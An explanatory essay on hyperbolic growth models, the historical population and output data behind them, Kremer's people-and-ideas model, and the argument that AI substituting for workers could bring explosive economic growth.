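# Hyperbolic models of long-run growth and the case for expecting transformative AI

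## Steady growth, accelerating growth and the argument about AI

Hyperbolic growth models are equations in which a population or an economy grows faster, in percentage terms, the larger it gets. Several researchers have fitted such equations to estimates of world population and output going back thousands of years. The equations match the broad shape of those estimates and, when extended forward, give enormous growth within decades. But world growth has held fairly steady for more than a century. Some forecasters interested in artificial intelligence (AI) think that economists can identify what stopped the earlier acceleration, and that AI could remove that obstacle.

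The forecasts are of gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP equals population times average output per person, so it can rise because there are more people or because each produces more. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), puts GWP in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. Roodman supposes that the earliest doublings took millennia.

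### The equations

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. It can be slow, despite the word's everyday sense. An economy that grows by 0.1% a year, for example, doubles every seven centuries. Growth is superexponential if the percentage rate rises over time. The rate might rise by one percentage point every century, from 1% to 2% and then to 3%, and output would still be finite on every future date. Hyperbolic growth is a narrower case, in which the percentage rate rises as a power of the economy's size.

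Write y for the size of the economy and t for time in years. Exponential growth obeys

dy/dt = s·y

where dy/dt is the amount the economy adds per year and s is a fixed number. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is s at every size. Hyperbolic growth obeys

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B above 0

and the same division gives a growth rate of s·y^B. The exponent B is the scale effect. It fixes how strongly growth responds to size: when the economy doubles, its growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^B. At B = 0 the response vanishes and the equation is the exponential one again.

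Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used this equation in 1960 to forecast world population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, recounts why they thought the exponential equation was too simple. If two populations each grow at 1% a year, their total also grows at 1%, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. Hyperbolic growth does require contact, since with B = 1, splitting an economy into two equal, isolated halves would make each grow at half the former rate. Contact can slow growth, as when people compete for the same land, or speed it up, as when they copy one another's inventions. A positive B means that contact speeds up growth on balance.

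To solve the hyperbolic equation, gather the terms in y on one side and integrate. From a starting size y₀ the result is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket begins at a positive value and shrinks by the same amount every year. Because the exponent outside it is negative, y rises without limit as the bracket approaches zero, which happens at the time

T = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

The finite-time singularity is the date at which the equation gives an infinite value. The term comes from mathematics and by itself implies nothing about machines.

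A simpler form of the date needs neither s nor the units of y. The starting growth rate, g, is s·y₀^B, so y₀^(−B) equals s/g. Substitute that into the formula for T and s cancels:

T = 1/(B·g)

The time left before the singularity is one divided by the product of the scale effect and the current growth rate. This holds at every point on the curve, so when an economy's growth rate has risen tenfold, the time left is a tenth of what it was.

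### A worked example

If B = 1 and an economy starts out growing at 1% a year, the rule gives 1/(1 × 0.01), or 100 years. The first doubling takes 50 years, by which time growth has reached 2% and 50 years remain. The next two doublings take 25 and 12.5 years. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into the century. A second economy starts at the same size but grows at a steady 1% a year.

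| Year | Size, hyperbolic (B = 1) | Growth rate, hyperbolic | Size, exponential (1% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.65 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.40 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 2.69 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 2.72 |

For the first few decades, steady and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart with rough data. Halfway to the singularity, the hyperbolic economy is only about a fifth larger than a steadily growing one that started with the same size and growth rate. *1960*, a Slate Star Codex blog essay for general readers, describes the singularity as the date when the doubling time falls to zero.

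### Two senses of "hyperbolic"

Some writers reserve the word "hyperbolic" for the case B = 1, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to size. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth of this kind, with the rate rising roughly linearly with the size of the world economy. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) tests whether this pattern held throughout the period from the start of farming to the twentieth century, and finds very little support for it.

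Roodman objected, in a comment beneath Garfinkel's post, that the question of a singularity turns on whether B is above 0. His own estimate for world output is about 0.55. The algebra is on his side, since T = 1/(B·g) is finite for every positive B. Start at 1% growth with B = 0.5 and the singularity comes after 200 years instead of 100. The doublings still shorten, only less abruptly: about 59 years, then 41, then 29. Evidence against B = 1 therefore leaves a singularity in place unless it also counts against every smaller positive value. (Part of Garfinkel's case does have that wider reach, because he also doubts that the ancient figures can show any long trend at all.)

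The size of B still matters a good deal for forecasting. At B = 0.01, the same economy would need 10,000 years to reach its singularity, so its growth would be exponential for practical purposes. Below, "hyperbolic" covers every B above 0, and "proportional hyperbolic growth" means B = 1.

### Why nobody takes the infinity literally

The economist Robert Solow, whose models of steady growth became standard, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Nobody in this debate expects output to become infinite, and Roodman gives several reasons why the equation must fail before the date when it predicts this. One is that its calculus treats innovation as a continuous stream of infinitely small improvements that spread around the world at once, while real inventions come in discrete steps and take time to adopt.

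That delay prevents the economy from reaching infinite size, but its growth is still strange. Suppose that the hyperbolic economy in the table adjusts its growth rate once a year instead of continuously. In year 100 it is about thirty times its starting size. Ten years later its size is still finite, but the number has more than twenty digits. Physical limits have to take effect well before that, because production runs on energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and both supply it at a finite rate. Roodman also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that singularities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

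Hyperbolic models predict infinite output on a finite date, which is impossible. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the fullest statement of the case for AI-driven acceleration, answers that every model applies only within some range and can still inform forecasts within it. He adds that in some models the growth rate keeps rising forever without output becoming infinite on any date. This defence is fair, but the singularity does not show where the range ends. The equation might break down when growth reaches 1,000% a year or when it reaches 4%, and a forecast for this century depends heavily on which.

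### Explosive growth and transformative AI

The forecasts concern finite thresholds. Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, roughly its present rate. In the worked example, the hyperbolic economy is about thirty times its starting size when its growth passes 30%, between three and four years before its singularity. A forecast of explosive growth therefore requires the equation to hold for most of its course, but not to the end.

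Davidson follows his colleague Ajeya Cotra in defining transformative AI as AI that raises world economic growth to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times its present rate. The definition depends on economic effect, so a system that outperformed every human scientist in an examination would not qualify if the world economy kept growing at 3%. Explosive growth, by contrast, refers only to the growth of output, whatever causes it.

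### The argument in outline

The record of growth supports two different extrapolations, depending largely on where one starts. In the countries with the highest technology and incomes, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. If that continues, then allowing for population and for poorer countries catching up, world growth in 2100 would be about the same as it is now or somewhat slower. A record that starts in 10,000 BCE, by contrast, mainly shows acceleration. On the raw figures alone, Davidson would trust the recent trend for the near future, because its data are better, and give the long-run trend more weight the further ahead he looks. The argument about AI is an attempt to explain both trends.

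1. **Growth accelerated for millennia.** On the figures that Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of those tenfold rises took about 6,400 years and the next about 500.

2. **A feedback between people and ideas caused the acceleration.** More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and in a world where food was scarce more output fed more people. This loop is the ideas feedback. It can produce acceleration, and not merely growth, because any number of people can use an idea at once. Double the workers and their tools and output doubles; improve the techniques they all share as well, and it more than doubles.

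3. **Falling fertility broke the feedback.** From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, a change that belongs to what demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output now went into making people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Another tenfold rise in growth would have followed within decades on the old pattern, and it did not come.

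4. **AI could stand in for people.** If AI systems could do the work of human beings, in research as well as in production, then society could add to its workforce by building more of them. More output would again mean more workers and more ideas, with machines in the place that children once had in the loop.

5. **So growth could accelerate again.** With the loop closed, the mechanism that sped up growth before 1880 would be at work once more.

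The steps need different kinds of support. The acceleration has to be measured, and for most of the period the measurements are poor. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who has used the same loop to argue that this century may be unusually important, rates the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit. The claim about ideas is causal, and a smooth curve through the data would not establish it, because other causes could have produced a similar curve. If something else drove the acceleration, AI workers might still raise growth, but there would be no particular historical reason to expect it. The step about AI is conditional. It concerns what would follow if machines could replace human workers very widely, and leaves open whether or when anyone will build them. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

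The argument is also an answer to a common criticism of AI predictions, that forecasters overestimate the future importance of their day's leading technology. It explains the past in terms of output, population and ideas over thousands of years, and includes AI only as a possible substitute for people. The answer is incomplete because the forecasters who chose AI as that substitute are living through an AI boom.

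## Where the figures for ancient population and output come from

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth, so scholars have had to estimate earlier population and output per person, the two components of GWP. A few scholars produced most of these estimates, and later researchers have largely reused them.

### Population

The economist Michael Kremer assembled the population series that much of this literature uses. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives the world's population at 38 dates from one million BCE to 1990.

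Roodman took his three oldest figures from Edward Deevey's 1960 article in *Scientific American*. Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE assumes 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land with 0.012 people per square kilometre. The economist Robin Hanson called such numbers speculation and replaced them with newer estimates in Hanson (2000). Roodman examined the replacements and found them no more reliable. For example, Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people is based on an area of 34.5 million square kilometres and a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, but those inputs multiply to almost 10 million. Roodman kept Deevey's figures, although his preferred estimate starts in 10,000 BCE and does not depend on them.

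Kremer and Roodman both rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. According to Kremer, he and Jones calculated their totals for dates after 200 BCE by adding up regional estimates from other authors, who worked mainly from historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, McEvedy and Jones had only archaeological and anthropological evidence.

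In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Seven of Kremer's 38 dates fall in that period. His figures for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BCE are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, so they almost double every thousand years. An author who assumed a steady growth rate would get much the same numbers, though real populations could conceivably have grown that evenly.

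### How McEvedy and Jones reached their numbers

The most thorough criticism of the *Atlas* is Timothy Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (*Journal of Economic History*, 2023), which argues that many of the *Atlas*'s estimates are little more than guesses and take no account of research since 1978. McEvedy and Jones were candid about the guesswork. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." They found no basis for calculating the Maghreb's population before the nineteenth century but gave earlier figures anyway. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their estimates begin in 400 BCE.

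McEvedy and Jones rarely explained how they had reached a number. In the working-paper version of the article, Guinnane (2021) infers their methods from their remarks and from patterns in the estimates. Sometimes they started with a country's first census and worked backwards. This can work where records of births and deaths survive, and historians have used it to reconstruct England's population back to 1541. Most countries have no such records, and for these McEvedy and Jones seem to have chosen round amounts of growth instead. Their estimates for Austria, for example, rise by 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. They also assigned the same growth to countries they thought were similar. For the years 1 to 1000, 35% of their countries have the same growth figure.

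Elsewhere they estimated population by judging what kind of economy a country had and how many people such an economy could feed. An economist who uses these figures as evidence of economic progress is therefore relying partly on those judgments about the economy.

They also defended their world total for 1 CE by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. That figure strongly affects whether growth appears to have sped up before 1500.

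Guinnane mainly criticizes studies that compare countries, whereas a hyperbolic model of the world needs only the total. Adding up many countries cancels errors if the errors in their estimates are independent. But when a third of the countries share the same guessed growth, a bad guess shifts all of their estimates in the same direction, so those errors don't cancel.

### Why the published series agree

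Roodman reports that published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. The U.S. Census Bureau lists several of these estimates, and some economists have cited its list as support for McEvedy and Jones's figures.

The agreement is weak evidence because the authors did not work independently. They copied earlier figures, adjusted them or extended them back in time, adding what they could from ancient censuses and from studies of how many people a given type of farming could support. McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to be consistent with earlier ones, so the agreement is, as Guinnane puts it, largely by construction. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose figures dominate the study of long-run income, drew heavily on the *Atlas* for populations before 1500. He revised it where he had better information, changing 23% of its figures for the year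 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

Later researchers reused figures that were already secondhand. The economist Brad DeLong took his populations from Kremer, as did Jones (1999) in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* Hanson and AI Impacts both took their output figures from DeLong. Fitting a hyperbolic curve to all of these series is therefore closer to one test than to five. DeLong (1998) warns that close agreement among the population estimates does not make them correct.

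HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, whose population estimates are used in climate models, gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Its compilers put the error at ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE, and interpolate linearly between those dates. They do not state how likely the true values are to fall within these ranges, and the oldest range cannot be taken literally because its lower end is a population of zero. Still, applying the 1 CE error to Kremer's figure of 170 million gives a range of about 43 million to 298 million, which is far wider than the disagreement among the published series.

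HYDE's population figures draw on earlier compilations. Its 2017 edition cites McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and a book by Massimo Livi-Bacci that appears to copy another series. Roodman saw no sign that HYDE added new information, and he declined to use its populations because interpolated values can be mistaken for extra observations. Newer editions of these datasets do not necessarily contain new evidence about the ancient world. Our World in Data, a statistics website, now uses HYDE's 2023 release for 10,000 BCE to 1799, and *Estimates of historical world population*, a Wikipedia table, lists a 2023 edition of Maddison beside the one from 2010.

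### Income per person

Maddison's estimates of average world income go back to 1 CE. In the 2010 edition, they are $467 a year in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes $400 a year, which he takes to be subsistence level. With a population of 4 million, that makes GWP $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE.

Over the ten thousand years before 1 CE, population grows more than fortyfold on Kremer's figures, while income per person rises by about 17%. Nearly all the growth in output therefore comes from growth in estimated population. Any error in the population series carries over almost in full to the output series, so GWP cannot serve as a separate check on the population figures.

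Between his fixed points, Roodman assumes that income moved in step with population, so that when population had covered half the proportional distance to its next known value, income had too. He points out that this can go wrong over short periods. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

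DeLong instead estimated income from population growth. His method assumes a Malthusian economy, in which scarcity limits population, so population should grow faster when incomes are higher. In data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, he found that each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relationship to Kremer's growth rates back to one million BCE, so he assigned about $117 more income per person to a population that grew 0.1 percentage points faster a year.

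Maddison later published his own estimates for some of the dates that DeLong had filled in, and for the first thousand years CE the two sets of estimates move in opposite directions. DeLong's method has income per person rising from $404 to $494, while Maddison's estimates fall slightly. Over the next five centuries, DeLong's figure rises only to $512, while Maddison's rises by a quarter. Roodman doubts that the modern link between population growth and income holds for the distant past, because DeLong measured it with data from the period when the world was ceasing to be Malthusian. The method is also biased towards showing acceleration, because whenever estimated population growth speeds up, estimated income per person rises too, and output, the product of population and income per person, speeds up by more than population does.

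DeLong also adjusted for the better quality and greater variety of modern goods, which adds an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. AI Impacts uses his figures without this adjustment. Roodman leaves it out too, reasoning that goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount he cannot estimate.

There are few alternatives. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review on the website of a book about the long-term future, considers two candidates for long-run world output, DeLong's series and the continuation of Maddison's. Its author knew of no others that came close to best practice. (Roodman's fitted curve keeps its general form with either.)

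### The figure for 1 CE

Much of the evidence that growth was already speeding up before 1500 comes from comparing population at three dates. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, so average annual growth rose from 0.037% in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for 1 CE were 50% higher, or 255 million, the rates would be 0.042% and 0.034%, which would mean that growth slowed.

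| | 170 million in 1 CE | 255 million in 1 CE |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.037% | 0.042% |
| Growth per year, 1 CE to 1500 | 0.061% | 0.034% |
| Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 1,850 years | 1,670 years |
| Doubling time, 1 CE to 1500 | 1,130 years | 2,030 years |

A higher population figure for 1 CE raises the growth rate before that date and lowers the rate after it, so a modest correction can turn the speed-up into a slowdown. The two rates are equal at about 231 million, which is 36% above Kremer's figure and well within HYDE's range. Maddison also tended to prefer higher estimates than McEvedy and Jones for Asia in 1 CE. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defends the idea of long-run acceleration, said he thought it quite plausible that the figure for 1 CE was wrong by a factor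 of two or more. He provisionally accepted that the figure could not support a conclusion about growth rates.

An error in the oldest figure distorts the estimated growth rate much less, because its effect is spread over ten thousand years. If only that figure changed, the population in 10,000 BCE would have to be under 400,000 instead of 4 million for the earlier growth rate to match the later one.

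The result also depends on which dates one compares. Kremer ends his second period in 1600 and gets 0.073% a year, because he includes a century of rapid growth. With that end date, growth still speeds up slightly if the population in 1 CE was 255 million. Other dates in the same table show population growth slowing, from 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BCE to 0.04% in the first thousand years CE. Growth after 1 CE looks fast only when compared with an average that includes several very slow millennia.

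Kremer anticipated complaints about the data and argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he was looking for. If the population estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a low population appears together with high growth, the opposite of what he predicted. But the same error makes growth before that date look too slow, so a single low figure for 1 CE can produce an apparent speed-up. Guinnane also points out that McEvedy and Jones rounded their numbers by fixed rules, so their errors are not the random kind economists usually assume.

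Kremer also considered whether McEvedy and Jones had built an acceleration into their figures. He thought they had not, because they seemed to picture population rising after a great invention and then levelling off. If they filled gaps at a steady exponential rate, they would have hidden a continuous acceleration. This is a fair defence against the charge that they invented the trend, but the figures are still guesses. Kremer found the same relation between population and its growth rate in series by Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand, though borrowing among the authors makes this weaker confirmation than it seems.

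His argument that early growth must have been tiny, however large the proportional errors, is more convincing. At 0.1% a year, a population multiplies by about 22,000 in ten thousand years, so 4 million people would have become 88 billion by 1 CE. Average growth before 1 CE was therefore far below the 1% or so of recent years. But the ancient figures cannot be used to determine how growth changed over that period.

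### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can study ancient population growth without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, seeds or bone from a settlement. More people should leave more such remains, so researchers collect the dates from a region, convert each into a spread of probable calendar years, add the spreads together, and use the height of the resulting curve as a rough index of population. The curve can show growth and decline but not, by itself, the number of people.

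*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, by Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), puts worldwide population growth at 0.04% a year through most of the last 12,000 years. That is very close to Kremer's average for the ten thousand years before 1 CE, so his average may be about right, even though it rests on old guesswork. The paper gives less support to the idea that growth accelerated steadily. The researchers found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foraging societies in North America at the same time, although many accounts treat farming as the cause of the first great rise in growth.

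Other work of this kind finds less even growth. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes research that found population booms and collapses in 10 of 12 European subregions between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, with falls of 30 to 60% in some places. Several of the regional studies that Garfinkel collected link population surges to the start of intensive farming. The ages of skeletons in European cemeteries also suggest that population growth sped up after farming arrived, which is hard to reconcile with a single growth rate for farmers and foragers.

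Christiano had not studied the radiocarbon dates closely, but he expected that he would not trust them on this question even if he did. He worries that the remains people leave depend on how they live as well as on how many of them there are. A village that stays in one place for generations might leave more datable material, or material that is easier to find, than the same number of people moving between camps. Its founding would then look like a burst of population growth. The distortion would be greatest when people took up farming, which is one of the periods in dispute. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the dates are nearly useless for telling a long acceleration from a few sudden jumps.

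### Growth since 1500

Christiano does not think losing the figure for 1 CE damages the case much. It removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but in his view the data since 1500, which are better, show it clearly. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.25% a year between 1500 and 1800, 0.59% in the nineteenth century and 1.8% in the 1950s.

Errors of the size that HYDE allows would not reverse this. If the population in 1500 was at the top of HYDE's range, about 31% above Kremer's figure, and the population in 1900 was 5% below his, growth over those four centuries would still have averaged about 0.25% a year, some six times the average from 10,000 BCE to 1500. The sources are also better from 1500 onwards, where Maddison relied on detailed studies of the major countries. For 1850 he changed 84% of the *Atlas* figures that Guinnane could compare, but the average difference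 was only 3%.

Garfinkel agrees that growth after 1500 was much faster than in the three centuries before, but he objects to reading much into the exact shape of the curve. For most of the world, population totals remained guesses until at least 1800, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He also thinks an unusual event may have distorted the start of the period. Potatoes and maize reached Europe, Asia and Africa from the Americas after 1492 and may have caused much of the early surge in population. One could count their arrival as a product of better ships, and so part of normal technical progress, or as a one-time windfall. Either way, a rise that began around 1500 could be the late stage of an ancient trend or the start of a new one, and figures from after that date are not enough to tell which.

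## Why a larger population might speed up invention

The ancient figures are too weak to show by themselves that growth was speeding up, so the case for a long acceleration needs a reason to expect one. Kremer offered a reason in 1993. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted a curve to world population without an economic model, and Kremer showed that two fairly ordinary assumptions lead to the same kind of curve. He assumed that more people make more inventions and, following Thomas Malthus, that the available technology limits how many people can live.

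### From people to ideas and back

The feedback works because any number of people can use an idea at once, a property economists call non-rivalry. Working out a new crop rotation takes the same effort whether a hundred farmers adopt it or a million. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Twice as many people then make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

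Output depends on technology, people and land. Kremer holds the amount of land fixed, which gives

Y = A·p^(1−f)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and f is land's share of output. He considers a third a generous estimate of f in a poor economy. Landlords who take a share of the harvest usually take less than half, and even very poor people spend some of their work on clothing, shelter and preparing food. If f is a third, doubling the number of people on the same land raises output by only 59%, and average income falls by about a fifth.

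In a Malthusian economy that fall would not last. Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below it, and in the simplest version of the model it adjusts at once. Twice as many people can therefore live on the same land only if technology has improved enough to keep their income where it was, which takes an improvement of 26%. In general,

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / f

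so with f = 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The simplest assumption about invention is that each person raises technology by a fixed percentage, g, every year:

growth rate of A = g·p

Putting the two equations together gives

growth rate of p = (g/f)·p

This is proportional hyperbolic growth, with B = 1. If the population doubles, technology improves twice as fast, so population also grows twice as fast. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, population would grow only exponentially. The feedback loop also depends on extra output leading to more people, as it did before fertility fell.

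Kremer adapted the model from the demographer Ronald Lee, who accepted Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objected that, if so, rising incomes should have weakened the pressure to invent, yet over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

### When ideas get harder to find

It is hard to square recent history with the assumption that each person always adds the same percentage to technology. World population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, so technology should have been improving more than twice as fast by the end. Productivity growth in fact stayed level or fell. Kremer allowed that this might be temporary, or a fault in the measurements, but he also adopted a more general equation that the economist Charles Jones had proposed in 1992:

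dA/dt = g·p·A^φ

The exponent φ describes the returns to research. Setting φ = 1 gives the simple assumption. At φ = 0, each person adds a constant amount of technology, so when technology doubles, each person's contribution halves in percentage terms. Below 0, the amount each person adds shrinks as technology advances.

Now double the population again. Technology must have risen by a factor of 2^f to feed the extra people. At that higher level, each person's percentage contribution is smaller by a factor of 2^((1−φ)·f), but twice as many people are contributing. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2^B, where

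B = 1 − (1 − φ)·f

The 1 comes from the additional inventors, and the amount subtracted from it comes from ideas getting harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic only if 1 − φ is less than 1/f.

Estimates of φ differ widely. Jones chose 0.5 when he simulated growth since 25,000 BCE. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied research and productivity in the United States from 1930 to 2015, and according to Roodman their result corresponds to a φ of −2.1. At that value, research effort has to grow by 3.1% for every 1% improvement in technology to keep technology improving at the same rate. Other evidence suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while growth in income per person has held steady. Roodman mentions the rising cost of keeping up with Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement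 in computer chips.

The values of B in this table are arithmetic from the formula, not published estimates.

| Returns to research (φ) | Land share (f) | B | Growth rate when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.83 | up 78% |
| −2.1 | 1/3 | −0.03 | down 2% |
| −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | up 61% |

With Jones's figure, growth is strongly hyperbolic. With the figure from Bloom and his colleagues and a land share of a third, the extra inventors almost exactly offset the extra difficulty of inventing, and population grows roughly exponentially. This shows how Garfinkel could conclude in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that newer data for a key parameter may remove the hyperbolic growth from Kremer's model.

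The cancellation depends on land having a large share. If the share is only 0.1, a 7% improvement in technology supports twice as many people, so ideas are only slightly harder to find once the population has doubled. Kremer mentions 0.1 as a possible value in a version of the model that includes capital. Roodman also uses it, in a model where capital, labour and skills each have a share of 0.3 and fixed natural resources have the rest. He finds that constant output is unstable for any φ above −9, so a small disturbance can send the economy into accelerating growth or into decline. The formula gives the same threshold, since 1/f is 10. Roodman measures research by inflation-adjusted spending instead of by how much skilled labour the money would buy. This lowers the estimate of φ from the American data to about −3, still far above −9.

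It is unclear which values suit the ancient world. A land share near a third seems more realistic for farming societies than 0.1, but the φ of −2.1 comes from an industrial country in the twentieth century, and improving a plough may have been a very different problem from improving a computer chip. φ also need not be constant. Kremer suggests that it may have been high for a while around the industrial revolution, when one invention led quickly to others, and Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. On these estimates, B before 1800 could have been anywhere from about zero to nearly 1, so the feedback between people and ideas makes hyperbolic growth possible but does not guarantee it.

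The formula also assumes that twice as many people do exactly twice as much research. They might achieve less, because more of them would duplicate one another's work. The economist Simon Kuznets thought they would achieve more, since so much invention happens in cities, where people can specialise and exchange ideas.

### Kremer's regressions

Kremer tested the model by comparing the world's population at each date in his table with its growth rate over the following period. The annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. On the fitted line, growth was close to zero at zero population, as it should be if the growth rate is proportional to population.

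Kremer then let the exponent, B, vary. When he gave longer periods more weight, he got 1.03 with data up to 1980 and 1.22 with data up to 1960. The earlier cut-off leaves out the years when falling fertility may have begun to slow growth. When he weighted all periods equally, he got 1.43 and 0.91, respectively. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt", because quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well.

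If φ is below 1, B can be 1 or more only if doubling the population more than doubles the amount of research. Kremer calculated how much more by assuming that B is 1, that land's share is a third, and that in modern economies technology improves by 2% a year while population grows by 1%. On these assumptions, φ is 0.4 and doubling the population multiplies research by about 2.3. These values reconcile the ancient and modern records, but they aren't further evidence that B is 1, because the calculation assumes it.

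Garfinkel's main objection is that such regressions will show a positive B whenever growth has risen and stayed high, even if it rose only once. A world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards would produce a positive B. To check whether the pattern is older than the industrial revolution, he ran a similar regression on population figures from 10,000 BCE, gradually adding later dates. B was significantly less than 1, but it did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750. With data up to 1700, plausible values ranged from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, as Kremer had, B was significantly above 0 for most of the record, but that result came mainly from a single data point covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which includes the beginning of farming.

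Kremer had checked for the same problem and got a more favourable result. In his weighted regressions, population helps to predict growth no matter which date after 4000 BCE he chooses as the end of the data. However, his sample starts a million years ago, so it includes a very long period of almost no growth, and any theory in which farming raised the growth rate would fit the contrast between that period and later ones. He also found signs of a break at 1800 when he left out the data after 1960, but not with the full sample.

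Roodman thought Garfinkel's criticism was overstated, because Kremer had also tested whether the regression's errors looked random. A curve of the wrong shape tends to run too high or too low for long stretches, which such tests can detect. They offer some protection, but Kremer had only 37 growth rates, many of them calculated from guesses, so the tests would easily miss a jump spread over a century or two. Roodman also criticized Kremer's method for treating each period's random shocks as if they arrived at the end, whereas an epidemic early in a century reduces the population and so changes growth for the rest of it.

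Even a perfect fit would not show that population causes invention. If the number of people made no difference and technology led to more technology, with φ at about 4, population growth in a Malthusian economy would still be proportional to population, because a large population would be a sign of advanced technology. Kremer rejects this explanation on modern evidence. If φ were 4, a doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, and nothing like that has happened since the Second World War. The explanation could still hold if φ was about 4 for most of history and then fell below 1, but he considers that less plausible than a model in which research requires people.

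### Regions separated by the rising sea

A better way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare populations that could not learn from each other. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the sea and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumes that all five regions started with similar technology and the same population density, so larger regions had more people. If people are the source of invention, the larger regions should have been more advanced in 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, whereas land area should make no difference if technology advances at its own pace.

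| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer found that the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but the Old World was ahead of them. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If every order were equally likely, the chance of this one would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had people, or 1 in 120 for all five.

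Those odds overstate the evidence, because larger regions differ in more than population. Davidson counts the ranking in favour of Kremer's model, but he notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which might be enough to explain why Australians did not discover farming earlier. A larger area is also likely to contain more such species, so geography could produce much the same order without any effect of population. Flinders Island adds little evidence, since a tiny community can die out for many reasons unrelated to its rate of invention.

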